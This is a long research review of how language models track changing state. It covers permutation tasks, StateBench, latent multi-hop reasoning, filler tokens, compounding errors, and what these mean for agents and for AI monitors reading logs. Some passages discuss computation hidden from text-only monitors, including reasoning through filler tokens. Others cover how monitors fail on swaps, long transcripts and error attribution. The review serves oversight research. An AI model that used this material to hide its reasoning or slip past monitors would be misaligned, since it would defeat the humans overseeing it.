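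The method a model learned depended mostly on its design and starting weights, and hardly on its size. Pythia models that had already trained on ordinary text tended to learn the purely pairwise method, while those that started from random weights tended to learn the shortcut. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two. Changing the order of the training data sometimes changed which method a model learned. Two models with the same design and equally good scores at the lengths seen in training can therefore fail differently on longer inputs.

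No model showed signs of processing permutations one at a time or of using a full constant-depth solution. The lack of a constant-depth solution is more surprising, because one exists for three objects. It may also help explain the results for A4 × Z5. If training tends to find the pairwise method even when a shallower one exists, longer sequences will need more layers.

These models also needed fewer layers than Merrill and Sabharwal's construction. Pythia-160M, which Li and colleagues used for most of their analysis, has 12 layers and handled sequences close to its training length of 100. Its depth is closer to the seven layers that Liu and colleagues' construction needs for 100 permutations. A suitably trained 40-layer model may therefore be able to track more swaps in one pass than the 256 estimated earlier.

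The internal patterns match what each method would produce, but this doesn't prove that a model follows the method exactly. Li and colleagues also leave open whether language models use either method to track situations described in ordinary language.

### Collecting the facts at the question

To answer questions about stories of objects in boxes, language models seem to process all the changes to a box in parallel. As described earlier, Tang and colleagues found that the models keep no running map of the boxes and collect the relevant facts when the question comes. A model could still process those facts in order at that point, applying each change in a later layer than the one before. Probes for the box's earlier contents would then work best in earlier layers than probes for its final contents, but both worked best in about the same layers.

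Tang and colleagues suspect that the difference from the permutation models arises because the stories name each object. They traced how CodeLlama-13B answers "Box 1 contains the" after an earlier sentence has placed a watch in that box:

1. In the early layers, attention heads at the earlier mention of Box 1 record where in the text the watch appears.
2. In the middle layers, heads at the box number in the question find that earlier mention and retrieve the location.
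3. Other middle-layer heads pass the location to the last token.
4. In the later layers, heads at the last token attend to the word "watch" and make it the likely output.

This lookup takes the same number of steps no matter how many sentences separate the watch from the question. The model uses it both for objects that start in a box and for objects added later.

Removal needs a different mechanism, because the word "jar" is still in the text after the jar has left the box. Probes showed that a sentence such as "Remove the jar from Box 2" leaves a signal of the removal at both the word "jar" and the box number. The researchers then erased each signal separately. Erasing the one at "jar" made the jar reappear in the model's answer, but erasing the one at the box number had no effect on the jar. So the model represents which box the jar was removed from but doesn't seem to use that information.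 Instead, it uses a signal that marks the jar as gone from every box.

The original test could not reveal this flaw because each object appeared in only one box, so removing it everywhere always gave the right answer. Tang and colleagues used their account of the mechanism to predict three errors, including the two described earlier, and wrote 300 stories to test each prediction. The last two columns show how often erasing the signal in the best single layer corrected the error.

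| Story | Errors, CodeLlama-13B | Errors, Llama-3.1-70B | Corrected, CodeLlama-13B | Corrected, Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove an object from a box that doesn't contain it | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Two boxes contain the same kind of object; remove it from one | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| Remove an object, then put it in another box | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

The corrections are good evidence that the signal causes most errors in the first two kinds of story. The last kind also requires the model to recognise that "put" came after "remove", and erasing the signal does not restore the order of events. The 50% in the bottom row is based on only a few errors.

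Accuracy also fell as a box went through more changes. With two worked examples in the prompt and no written reasoning, Llama-3.1-70B listed a box's contents correctly 91% of the time after one change and 57% after seven. The researchers ran it with four bits per weight, which may have lowered both figures. Too little depth probably didn't cause the decline, since the lookup doesn't need more layers to handle more changes.

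### From small models to deployed ones

Tang and colleagues worked out the removal mechanism mainly in CodeLlama-13B. All three errors they predicted also appeared in the larger Llama model, but at very different rates. A mechanism found in a small model can therefore suggest which tests to run on a large one, but not what the results will be.

Failures in small experiments are harder to interpret than successes. When Merrill and colleagues trained their four-layer networks to combine tracking with recall, every design failed at a learning rate of 0.001, including the hybrid that later scored 100%. They then ran 120 trials with lower learning rates and different random starting points, and reported the best run for each design. A network can thus fail because of unlucky settings, but a single good run shows that it can learn the task.

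The tasks are also simpler than real work in ways that could change which design does best. In the Python sessions, every swap is visible. In real programs, whether a change happens often depends on something hidden, such as a random number or a reply from another system. Siems and colleagues point out that a model must then track how likely each possible state is, and show that a linear recurrent network can have trouble doing so. In one of their examples, a program repeatedly swaps two of its three variables with a probability of one half, then reveals where one of them is. The stored number for the other variable halves in every round. After 20 rounds it is below one millionth, and eventually it is lost to rounding errors. The type of network that did best on visible swaps could lose track of the state in ordinary code.

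It's also unclear how far the data requirements apply to deployed models. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that these requirements may help explain why language models become less reliable on long inputs, and may make it harder to train agents that operate software. But they tested only small networks on artificial tasks, and they leave code execution and interaction histories to future work. Deployed models have trained on far more text, although little of it consists of long sequences of updates with the correct state marked.

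The successes of small models may matter more for oversight than their failures. A 12-layer transformer learned to compose close to 100 permutations without writing out intermediate steps, after training on 900,000 sequences with the correct arrangement labeled at every step. Developers could generate similar data for other kinds of state tracking. A deeper model trained this way could do in a single pass some of the work that today's models write out, and a monitor that reads only the text would not see those steps.

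## Tests of large models with and without written reasoning

A large model may lose track of a state because it has too few layers for the task, because it learned a method that fails on sequences of that length, or because it made one mistake in a long series of otherwise correct steps. These causes can produce the same wrong answer, so researchers try to separate them by changing the kind of update, the wording, or how much the model can write before it answers.

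### StateBench

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* introduces a benchmark called StateBench, with one task for each of its four levels. The researchers first generate a swap task. It gives each variable a starting value, then swaps variables by way of a temporary one and sometimes sets a variable to a new constant. They get the three easier tasks by rewriting the lines. In this small example, a starts at 3, b at 7 and tmp at 0, and values wrap around after 9:

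| Level | Lines of code | Final a and b |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | `tmp = a; a = b; b = tmp` | 7 and 3 |
| Increment | `tmp = tmp + 3; a = a + 4; b = b + 6` | 7 and 3 |
| Overwrite | `tmp = 3; a = 7; b = 3` | 7 and 3 |
| Write once | `tmp = 0; a = 3; b = 7` | 3 and 7 |

At the write-once level, every line repeats a variable's starting value. The four versions have the same number of variables and update them at the same points, so a difference in accuracy should come from the kind of update. The sequences have 2 to 16 variables and up to 64,000 updates, and the longest prompts have nearly a million tokens. Each sequence comes with the correct final state and four wrong ones.

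Every sequence also comes in six formats, which present the same updates as code, instructions for spreadsheet cells, colours painted on cubes, people moving between rooms, status lights, or "magic numbers" scattered through an unrelated essay. The last format imitates RULER, the long-input test on which Olmo Hybrid did well.

The researchers trained models with 275 million parameters on 8 to 256 updates and tested them on up to 64,000. Transformers learned the write-once and overwrite tasks at the training lengths. Those without position encodings began to fail as soon as the sequences got longer, while those with rotary encodings stayed accurate up to about ten times the training length. Neither kind fully learned the swap task, even at the training lengths. Gated DeltaNet networks, and hybrids that combine them with transformers, made very few errors up to 64,000 updates on every task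 except swaps. On swaps, the Gated DeltaNet that can reverse signs stayed accurate up to about ten times the training length, while the version that can't reverse signs failed just past the training length.

That second version's success on increments was surprising because networks of this kind had supposedly been proved unable to compute even parity. The proof assumed exact arithmetic. With rounding to two decimal places, one fixed update can switch the memory between (0.12, 0.15) and (0.11, 0.16), which is enough to tell odd from even. The small trained networks may or may not use this method.

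Models trained on ordinary text did worse. Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid, each with 7 billion parameters, did well on write-once tasks and reached about 90% on overwriting in each model's best format. They did no better than guessing on swaps at any sequence length. The shortest sequences have only eight updates, which take three rounds of the pairwise method. The hybrid's recurrent layers can express swaps without that method. Both models therefore had the capacity to track swaps in short sequences but had not learned to do so.

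The format also had a large effect. Small models answered write-once questions almost perfectly in the RULER format but scored close to chance when the same sequence described spreadsheet cells. The 7B models also handled longer sequences better in the RULER format. Rewording a task does not change how many dependent steps it needs, so these differences also suggest that training affects the results.

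### Commercial models on StateBench

The researchers also tested four commercial models from September 2026: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. These models had to produce the final state instead of choosing from five options. All four did well on write-once and overwrite tasks. On increments and swaps, their accuracy fell as the input grew and reached chance level between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. At 15 to 25 tokens per update, that is very roughly 400 to 4,000 updates.

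The paper calls these models "reasoning LLMs" but does not report, in its text or appendix, whether they could write out their reasoning before answering or how many tokens they could use. If they wrote the state after every update, a token limit could explain the failure, but the single-pass limit could not. Writing the values of 16 variables after each of 4,000 updates takes at least 64,000 tokens.

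The commercial models were good at overwriting but bad at both increments and swaps. Even if they wrote no reasoning, this pattern doesn't look like the result of a depth limit, because in theory longer sequences require more layers for swaps but not for increments.

Sensitivity fits that pattern better. For StateBench, the researchers measured sensitivity as the share of steps at which changing a variable's value could change the final output. The median was 8% for the write-once and overwrite tasks, 76% for increments and 75% for swaps. Hahn and Rofin explained that high sensitivity makes a task harder for a transformer to learn. It also means that an error at almost any step can make the answer wrong. The 275M models were also less accurate on swaps when the sequences were more sensitive. Ordering the training data from low to high sensitivity made almost no difference, apart from a small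 gain for transformers with rotary encodings.

The researchers ran the same measurement on CruxEval, a collection of short Python functions with known inputs and outputs. Sensitivity was very low for many functions and very high for many others, with fewer in between. The researchers conclude that the harder kinds of state tracking matter for real code. But sensitivity is a proportion, so three lines that each build on the last are enough to reach the maximum. The results therefore suggest that dependent updates are common in code, but not that programs often contain thousands in a row.

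### Answers without written reasoning

Tests that forbid written reasoning show more clearly what a model can compute in one forward pass. The question "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" requires two lookups in sequence, because a model must find that Tesla died at 86 before it can identify element 86 as radon. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, made models answer such questions immediately.

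| Model | Correct, two lookups | Correct, three lookups |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler tokens | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler tokens | 60% | 34% |

Always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. With four lookups, every model was at or near chance. The Gemini results are less certain because users cannot switch off Gemini's reasoning. Greenblatt started the model's answer for it and marked any response that came back with reasoning as wrong, but the model could occasionally have reasoned without the service returning that reasoning.

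Accuracy would fall with each extra lookup if a model had too few layers, but also if it recalled facts unreliably. To remove the need for recall, Greenblatt put tables of all the relevant facts in the prompt. Claude Opus 4.5 then answered every two- and three-lookup question correctly and more than 75% of four-lookup questions, as long as the prompt repeated the problem and the tables. It therefore has enough layers for three dependent lookups when the facts are in the prompt.

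Recalling two facts in sequence may need more layers, because the knowledge for the second lookup has to be stored above the layers where the first one finishes. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) cites an experiment by Biran and colleagues that supports this. In the models studied, the result of the first lookup appeared in early layers and the second lookup took place in later ones. Copying a vector from a late layer back into an earlier one gave the model another chance to use it, and corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers. In those cases, the model had the knowledge it needed, but the first lookup finished too late for the model to use it.

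Training also affects performance. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), every model tested recalled a person's birth year at least 99.1% of the time when the prompt contained no background text. When finding the year required going through a second person, only transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%. They lost most of their advantage over guessing when 500 tokens of background text came first. The text didn't add any lookups, so the models had learned the skill only weakly.

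Language models combine facts much more easily when they can look them up in parallel. In January 2023, Leo Gao predicted that models would continue to struggle to combine facts without written reasoning. One of his test questions, to be settled by 2026, asked for the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each answered it correctly in all 128 attempts. On a larger set of such sums, with each problem repeated five times, Opus 4.5 scored 85.7%. It scored only 7.3% on similar questions that asked for the element whose atomic number equals the sum, which requires another lookup that depends on the sum.

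In December 2025, Greenblatt also tested models on about 900 mathematics problems, most of them from middle school competitions. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% without written reasoning and 91% with up to 12,000 tokens of it. With the problem repeated five times and still no written reasoning, its 50% time horizon was about 3.5 minutes, meaning it solved about half of the problems that would take a strong high school competitor that long. The human times are rough because Opus 4.5 itself estimated them.

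### Measured effects of filler tokens

Language models from before 2024 gained nothing from filler tokens unless they were specially trained. In Greenblatt's mathematics tests, appending the numbers from 1 to 300 to the problem raised Opus 4.5's score from 45% to 51%, and repeating the problem had the same effect. The wording that introduced the filler made no noticeable difference, which counts against the idea that the prompt just encouraged the model to try harder. Filler also raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on the lookup questions, from 46% to 60% on those that required two lookups and from 18% to 34% on those that required three.

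Brauer and colleagues found similar gains in DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two large models whose internal vectors researchers can examine.

| Task | DeepSeek V3, without and with filler | Kimi K2, without and with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Add two recalled facts | 21%, 24% | 27%, 36% |
| Find the last letter of a name that must be looked up | 61%, 70% | 69%, 75% |
| Solve a chain of equations | 31%, 61% | 18%, 36% |

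Dots, ordered numbers and the alphabet all helped as filler, but scrambled numbers or letters helped less. Filler placed before the question didn't help, because its tokens cannot attend to text that comes after them.

The largest gain from filler was on a chain of equations, where each value depends on the one before, even though filler does not let a model compute more dependent steps. To see why, Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens, a method that converts a vector from the middle of a model into the tokens the model would predict if it stopped there. In DeepSeek V3, the intermediate values appeared in the same order from lower to higher layers with and without filler, but the filler dots spread this work over more positions. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. Filler thus seems to help a model use its existing layers better.

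The model also relied on what it computed at the dots. The researchers took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, and copied the model's internal data at the dots from the first question to the second. When the model then answered the second question, the first question's answer rose from about the 96th most likely output to the 11th, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

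The reasoning model Kimi K2.5 could produce its own filler. When the researchers told it not to reason in words and gave it examples with filler, it complied in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy on the equations rose from 29% to 39% with 25 dots and to 46% with 25 counting tokens. A reader learns nothing from such filler, but the researchers could often recover the hidden intermediate values from the model's vectors. They converted the vectors into likely tokens and had another language model interpret those tokens, which recovered the values in 82–94% of cases across the models and tasks. All the tasks had clear intermediate values, which probably made decoding easier.

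### Compounding errors

A model that writes down its results can follow a much longer chain, but each step is another chance to slip. If it gets each step right with probability p, errors are independent and it never corrects one, its chance of completing t steps is pᵗ. At 99% per step, that comes to about 37% over 100 steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the number of steps H at which the success rate falls to s:

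H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Success over 100 steps | Steps before success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | about 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | about 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | about 6,931 |

Cutting the error rate by a factor of ten therefore lets a model complete tasks about ten times as long. An improvement that barely changes a model's score on a test of single steps can determine whether the model finishes a long task.

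To measure execution separately from planning, Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned common words numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, had to add its number to a running total, and had to output only the new total. It could read its previous total, so each turn took only one lookup and one addition. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but by turn 15 even the best in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs.

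Accuracy also fell from turn to turn, which simple compounding doesn't predict. Sinha and colleagues replaced the earlier totals with histories containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors a history contained, the more mistakes the model made at turn 100. Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after a correct history but still got worse after a faulty one, probably because models learn to continue text in keeping with what came before, including its mistakes. Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason in writing didn't show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

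The researchers then gave the models many words in a single turn and measured the longest list each model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, none of the models tested, including DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, managed more than six words. With written reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If errors were independent, GPT-5 must have handled each word correctly about 99.99% of the time.

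Sinha and colleagues point out that adding a list of numbers is in TC0, so a fixed number of layers can in principle do it at any length. The limit of six words therefore may not be a depth limit. They next tested the models on multiplying 2×2 matrices, which theorists believe requires depth that grows with the number of matrices. Without written reasoning, the models could not multiply even two, and a chain of two is too short to show the effect of chain length either.

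Averages over several models can hide how errors build up. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026), the average accuracy of 15 models on arithmetic procedures fell from 63% with 5 steps to 20% with 95. If every model had the same constant error rate per step, 63% at 5 steps would imply about 0.02% at 95. The observed 20% is possible if some models rarely make mistakes and others often do. Accuracy also fell by 24 percentage points when a step could depend on a value from up to seven steps earlier instead of the one just before.

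### Finding the step that went wrong

When a model writes out the state after each step, tests can show which part of a step fails. In *Debugging code world models*, Rahmani (2026) studied a language model trained on execution records of Python programs. The model writes each command the program executes, followed by the values of all the variables. It had to follow 8 to 128 commands that rearranged five variables.

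The model's accuracy collapsed beyond 64 commands, and GPT-5's also fell as programs got longer. Most of the first model's failures began when it wrote a command that wasn't the next one in the program. It then applied the wrong command correctly, and every later state was wrong. When Rahmani supplied the right command at each step, the first model was still 90% accurate after 128 commands, or about 99.9% per update, so its main problem was copying the program.

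Written reasoning doesn't guarantee success on long sequences, because a model can learn a way of writing out its reasoning that works only at the lengths it was trained on. In *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States*, Amos, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained versions of a model with 0.5 billion parameters on two tasks in plain English, parity and updates to several integer variables. They trained every version to 100% accuracy at the training lengths and then tested it on sequences of up to 100 updates.

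| Longest training sequence | Parity, no written reasoning | Parity, written reasoning | Variables, no written reasoning | Variables, written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 updates | 55% | 12% | 2% | 7% |
| 20 updates | 58% | 38% | 2% | 35% |
| 40 updates | 60% | 64% | 2% | 88% |

Guessing gives 50% on parity, so written reasoning made the model worse on that task when the training sequences were short. Longer training sequences helped a great deal with the same number of layers. Amos and colleagues also tried a design in which the model writes short notes while it reads and feeds a compressed version of each into the next part of the input. It scored at least 98% on parity after training on only 10 updates, but reached 34% on the variables.

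Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, tested a much longer chain. They asked OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to compute MD5, a standard function that turns any text into a 128-bit code. The model had to make 196 calls to simple tools, carrying four 32-bit numbers from call to call. At 99% accuracy per call, it would get the whole chain right about 14% of the time.

On one hosting provider, 34 of 105 runs produced a code, and 21 of those codes (62%) were correct. The other 71 runs produced no code, so 20% of all runs succeeded. Some of those 71 were development runs that the researchers had stopped, so the success rate for uninterrupted runs is probably between 20% and 62%. On a second provider, only 2 of 73 runs produced a code, and both codes were wrong.

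The tools did the arithmetic, so the errors came from keeping track of the state. The most common error was in the step that moves the four numbers to new positions at the end of each round, a small permutation like a move in the cup game. Some other errors were too regular to be random. Seven long runs skipped exactly rounds 40 to 47, and none of the successful runs did.

Removing the model's earlier reasoning from its context made runs fail, and moving the same words into its ordinary visible messages didn't help. Those runs usually failed within the first 24 calls. The model could still read the moved text and had the same number of layers. Only the text's place in the format had changed, so the model had probably learned to rely on its reasoning only where it normally appears.

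Voting can correct random errors, but not errors a model makes regularly. If a model is right 99% of the time at each step, taking the majority answer of three independent tries raises its accuracy to about 99.97% per step, and its chance of completing 100 steps from 37% to 97%. In a second experiment, Pai and Xian replaced the tools with copies of the language model, and a vote among three samples corrected most arithmetic slips. But if a model is right only 40% of the time at a particular step, the majority of three is right 35% of the time. *LEAD* (2026) identifies this as a bottleneck in long tasks, because a single step that a model consistently gets wrong can make success almost impossible even with voting.

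Voting can still support very long tasks if the individual steps are reliable enough. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a system that sustained a million steps by dividing the task into small parts, checking each part for errors and taking votes.

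## Predicting the failures of agents and of the models that monitor them

Suppose an agent manages three servers. Server a is the primary, which handles live traffic. Server b is the standby, which takes over if the primary fails, and server c is the backup, which holds spare copies of the data. The agent swaps the roles of a and b, then swaps the roles of b and c, and then wipes c.

| | a | b | c |
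|---|---|---|---|
| Start | primary | standby | backup |
| After swapping a and b | standby | primary | backup |
| After swapping b and c | standby | backup | primary |

A monitor that uses only the first assignment will treat c as a backup, and wiping a backup may be routine. But c is now the primary, so the agent has wiped the live server. Only one line of the log gives c's role, and it is out of date. The line that changed the role doesn't include the new one.

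Lack of depth cannot explain a mistake here, because the pairwise method composes two swaps in a single round. As with four cups, a fixed number of layers could in principle track three servers through a log of any length. The predictions below are therefore based mainly on what models tend to learn. Models are good at looking up stated facts but bad at composing changes. For example, CodeLlama-13B removed a hat from the wrong box.

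### Which logs should be hard

A log should be easy to read if some line states the current value, and hard if the reader has to work it out from earlier lines. A server's location is easy to find because it never changes. A role that the agent sets directly ("c is now the primary") is almost as easy, since only the latest such line matters.

Running totals are harder because every entry affects the answer. If the log records that the agent added 40 GB to c and later removed 15 GB, missing either entry makes the total wrong. The same is true of a setting that each entry toggles.

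A series of renames can swap the contents of two files without the contents appearing in any line. For example, an agent could swap configuration files b and c by renaming b to "old", then c to b, then "old" to c. If every rename used a name that had never occurred before, the reader would only have to follow a chain of names, one lookup at a time.

With nested undo, an "undo" line doesn't name the change it cancels, so the reader has to match undos to changes, much like closing brackets to opening ones, and then work out the effect of the remaining changes. If one undo comes between the second swap and the wipe, c is the backup again and the wipe is harmless.

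| Log entries | Expected difficulty | Likely error by an agent | Likely error by a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts written once | Low | Few errors | Few errors, unless the log is very long |
| Values set directly | Low to moderate | Acts on an earlier value | Judges by an earlier value |
| Running totals and toggles | High | Overfills a disk | Approves the copy that overfills it |
| Swaps, and renames that reuse names | High | Wipes the primary | Approves the wipe |
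| Nested undo | High | Relies on a change that no longer holds | Approves a harmful wipe or flags a harmless one |

This order matches the results of StateBench, where commercial models did well on the two easier levels but no better than chance on long sequences of increments and swaps.

### Verdicts with and without written state

AI developers typically monitor a frontier agent by having another frontier agent review its actions and reasoning text, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says monitoring should detect mistakes as well as unauthorised actions.

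An agent sees the role changes one at a time. It can write down the new roles after each swap, and it can query the servers for their roles before it wipes anything. A monitor that only reads the log sees all the changes at once and can't query the servers.

If the monitor gives its verdict immediately, a single forward pass has to find the relevant swaps, compose them and check the result against the rule that nobody may wipe a primary. If it first writes "a standby, b primary, c backup" and then "a standby, b backup, c primary", it only has to look up c in the last line. Writing out intermediate states should therefore help a lot with swaps, totals and undos, but little with facts written once.

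Errors compound when a monitor writes out every state. A monitor that gets each line right 99.9% of the time has about a 37% chance of following 1,000 swaps without a mistake. It can improve those odds by working backwards from the wipe. Server c got its role from b in the last swap, b got that role from a in the swap before, and a started as the primary. Swaps between other servers don't matter. With 50 servers and 1,000 random swaps, only about 40 affect the answer, so the chance of a correct trace rises to 96% if the monitor finds the right 40.

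### An experiment with file locks

The closest test of these predictions is in *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026), which tested an agent rather than a monitor. The agent worked in a small file system with four files, each locked or unlocked, and had to move every unlocked log file to an archive without touching a locked file. The first message gave the state of every lock. After the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job toggled one lock and reported which file it had changed, but not whether that file was now locked. To work out whether a file was locked, the agent had to combine its last stated value with the toggles since then, which is a parity problem. Episodes lasted at most eight turns and the whole history stayed in the prompt, so long context was not a factor.

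When the Qwen3-8B agent gave commands without reasoning first, 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked one. When it reasoned before each command, between 1.4% and 2.3% did, depending on how much earlier text stayed in the prompt. For Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning lowered the rate from 15.2% to between 3.4% and 4.8%.

The researchers also asked the models directly whether a file was locked, which is close to what a monitor has to judge. They scored how well the answers separated locked files from unlocked files, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B scored 0.99 if nothing had toggled the lock since its value last appeared in the log. After an odd number of toggles it scored 0.28, below chance, because it favoured the outdated value, which is the error predicted for the server monitor. Reasoning raised that score to 0.77. Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.56 after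 an odd number of toggles, with or without reasoning.

State-tracking failures nevertheless explain few of the agent's violations. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B tried to move or delete a locked log file 112 times. In 106 of those attempts, the file had been explicitly listed as locked in the log and nothing had toggled it since. When asked about such files, the model nearly always answered correctly. Much of the benefit of reasoning must therefore have come from connecting a known state to the rule rather than from working out the state.

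### Finding the mistake in a log

Models that read agents' logs after a failure do poorly at finding the mistake. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 logs of failed tasks from systems in which several agents work together. Three experts spent 84 hours marking the agent responsible in each log and the decisive step, which is the earliest step whose correction would have made the task succeed. GPT-4o then tried to identify both. The table shows its results with and without the task's correct answer in the prompt, averaged over two kinds of system.

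| How GPT-4o read the log | Named the right agent | Named the right step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Repeatedly choosing the half with the error | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| One step at a time, stopping at the first error | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Random guessing | 20.6% | 11.6% |

Reading the whole log helped the model compare agents but made it worse than random guessing at picking the decisive step. Its accuracy at this fell to nearly zero on the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps, though a longer log also has more wrong steps to choose from. Asking the model to reason in its answer improved every score, but switching to a reasoning model didn't reliably help. When the models read logs from one carefully built system a step at a time, OpenAI's o1 found 13.8% of the decisive steps, GPT-4o found 7.9% and DeepSeek R1 found 6.9%.

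These logs come from tasks such as answering questions with web searches. To judge a step, the experts sometimes had to visit the web page and check whether the agent had overlooked something on it. A monitor that has only the log can misjudge such a step for reasons unrelated to state tracking.

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) sets a harder task, in which a model has to give the type and location of each of the 841 errors marked in 148 agent traces. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with a joint score of 18% on traces from web research and 5% on traces from software repair. Scores fell as the traces got longer, and three of the eight models tested could not fit the software traces into their context. More reasoning helped a little, raising o3's score for naming error types (on a scale from 0 to 1) from 0.264 at low effort to 0.296 at high effort.

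Nearly every model scored zero on what Deshpande and colleagues call "context handling failures", the error type closest to state tracking. But this type also covers forgotten instructions. In one example, an agent prints a long output despite an instruction to print at most 500 characters. That instruction is given once and does not change, so the low scores do not show that changing state caused the difficulty.

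Newer models still struggle to find the decisive error in a failed run. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed runs with an average of 156 steps. Half of the decisive errors occurred at least 48 steps before the end. On a subset of 200 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol found the exact step 17% of the time when it read the whole log at once. It reached 30% with a method that first gathers suspicious steps and then checks whether each error was already present in earlier instructions. People also find the task hard, and two annotators labelling the same run chose the same step only 40% of the time, though experts later reviewed the disagreements.

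One of those runs shows that an error can persist even when no complicated tracking is involved. A travel-planning agent recorded nightly hotel prices as the price for two nights. Later planning and checking steps copied the wrong figure, and a correction to the food and activity budget left it in place. A monitor could find this mistake by comparing one recorded price with its source.

Working backwards through dependencies, as suggested for the servers, has had mixed results. *FALAT* (2026) describes a method that traces how decisions, tool outputs and messages depend on one another. On the two kinds of log in Zhang, Yin and colleagues' Who&When dataset, it found 46.0% and 29.1% of the decisive steps, against 38.8% and 18.9% for the best model without it. But on the longer runs of *LongRCA Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol found only 14% of the steps with this method, fewer than by reading the whole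 log. Perhaps a model is more likely to miss a link when the chain of dependencies is long.

Scores for finding the step where an agent went wrong can also mislead, because a model can gain accuracy by guessing where errors usually occur. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) therefore measures the gain over a guess based on position alone.

### Long logs with no state to track

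Long transcripts can make monitors less reliable even when the task requires no state tracking. *Classifier Context Rot* (Martin and Roger) tested how well models notice a coding agent's subtly dangerous actions. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 missed these actions 2 to 30 times more often after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity than when the actions appeared alone. The models could recognise the danger without the earlier text, so the misses are unlikely to come from a failure to combine earlier state changes. Periodic reminders in the transcript recovered part of the loss, so the monitor's instructions also matter.

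*The Oversight Gap* (2026) varied the length of transcripts from 2 to 64 turns. In each transcript, only one request, at the midpoint, had any bearing on the right verdict. Two of the seven monitors were nearly perfect on short transcripts but barely better than chance on long ones. Nothing in their results on short transcripts predicted the decline.

In agents, too, long context can cause failures that look like lost state. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) links long context to premature, uncertain answers in long searches.

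None of these studies separates the effect of state tracking in a monitor from the effects of length and instructions. The attribution benchmarks mix all three. In *LongRCA Bench*, accuracy was highest for the shortest group of runs, but it didn't fall steadily as runs got longer, and the groups also contained different kinds of task. The lock experiment separates changing state from long context, but it tests small agents.

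Researchers could test this directly by giving monitors two equally long versions of the server log, one recording swaps and the other stating each server's new role. Each monitor would get the same instructions and judge each version twice, once immediately and once after writing out the state. If monitors are weak at state tracking, writing out the state should improve their judgments more for the log of swaps than for the log of stated roles.

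### Keeping the state outside the model

The simplest remedy is to change the log. If it records "b: primary to backup, c: backup to primary" instead of "swap b and c", a reader only has to find the latest line about c to know its role. The software that makes the swap has access to both roles, so it can write this line without a language model.

In the lock experiment, Qwen3-8B made fewer unsafe moves when the record of events was clearer. Mouseli and Moayedi labelled each announcement with its place in the sequence and explained that each was a separate event. Unsafe moves after a file became locked fell from 26 to 13 in 75 cases. The labels made no clear difference when the model didn't reason.

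Memory systems can also record which facts have replaced which. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) tests whether agents answer with the current fact or an outdated one. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a memory system that tracked replacements gave the current fact 36.3% of the time, compared with 20.5% for the best alternative. Adding this tracking to six existing memory and retrieval systems raised their accuracy by 32 to 67 percentage points.

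Still, a correct record does not guarantee a safe action. Mouseli and Moayedi placed an accurate table of all the locks right before Qwen3-8B's command. The share of attempts that targeted locked files fell from 49% to 32%, but it was 6% when the model wrote its own reasoning. The model also attempted more moves with the table, so the total number of violations did not fall.

A program can enforce the rule instead. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) compares agents given a raw transcript, a checklist, instructions at each turn, or a gate that refuses forbidden actions and updates its record only after an action has run. On an airline customer service benchmark, the gate raised the success rate of an agent with 235 billion parameters from 39% to 54%, but made no difference to a smaller agent that rarely broke the airline's policy. On a benchmark where the agent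 had to recognise the right cue to act, the smaller agent did worse with a gate that enforced mistaken judgments than with a raw transcript.

A gate suits the server example because the role of c is recorded. It would be less reliable at deciding whether anyone still needs the data on a backup. *Beyond Memory* (2026) similarly notes that a system that keeps audited records of an agent's progress works less well when that progress consists of uncertain inferences that nobody can check independently.

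Agents can also check the state of the environment. In the lock task, one command reveals whether a file is locked. In 36 of the 75 cases where a toggle had just locked a file, Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning checked the file instead of acting. In the server example, an agent that checks c's current role just before the wipe doesn't need the whole history.

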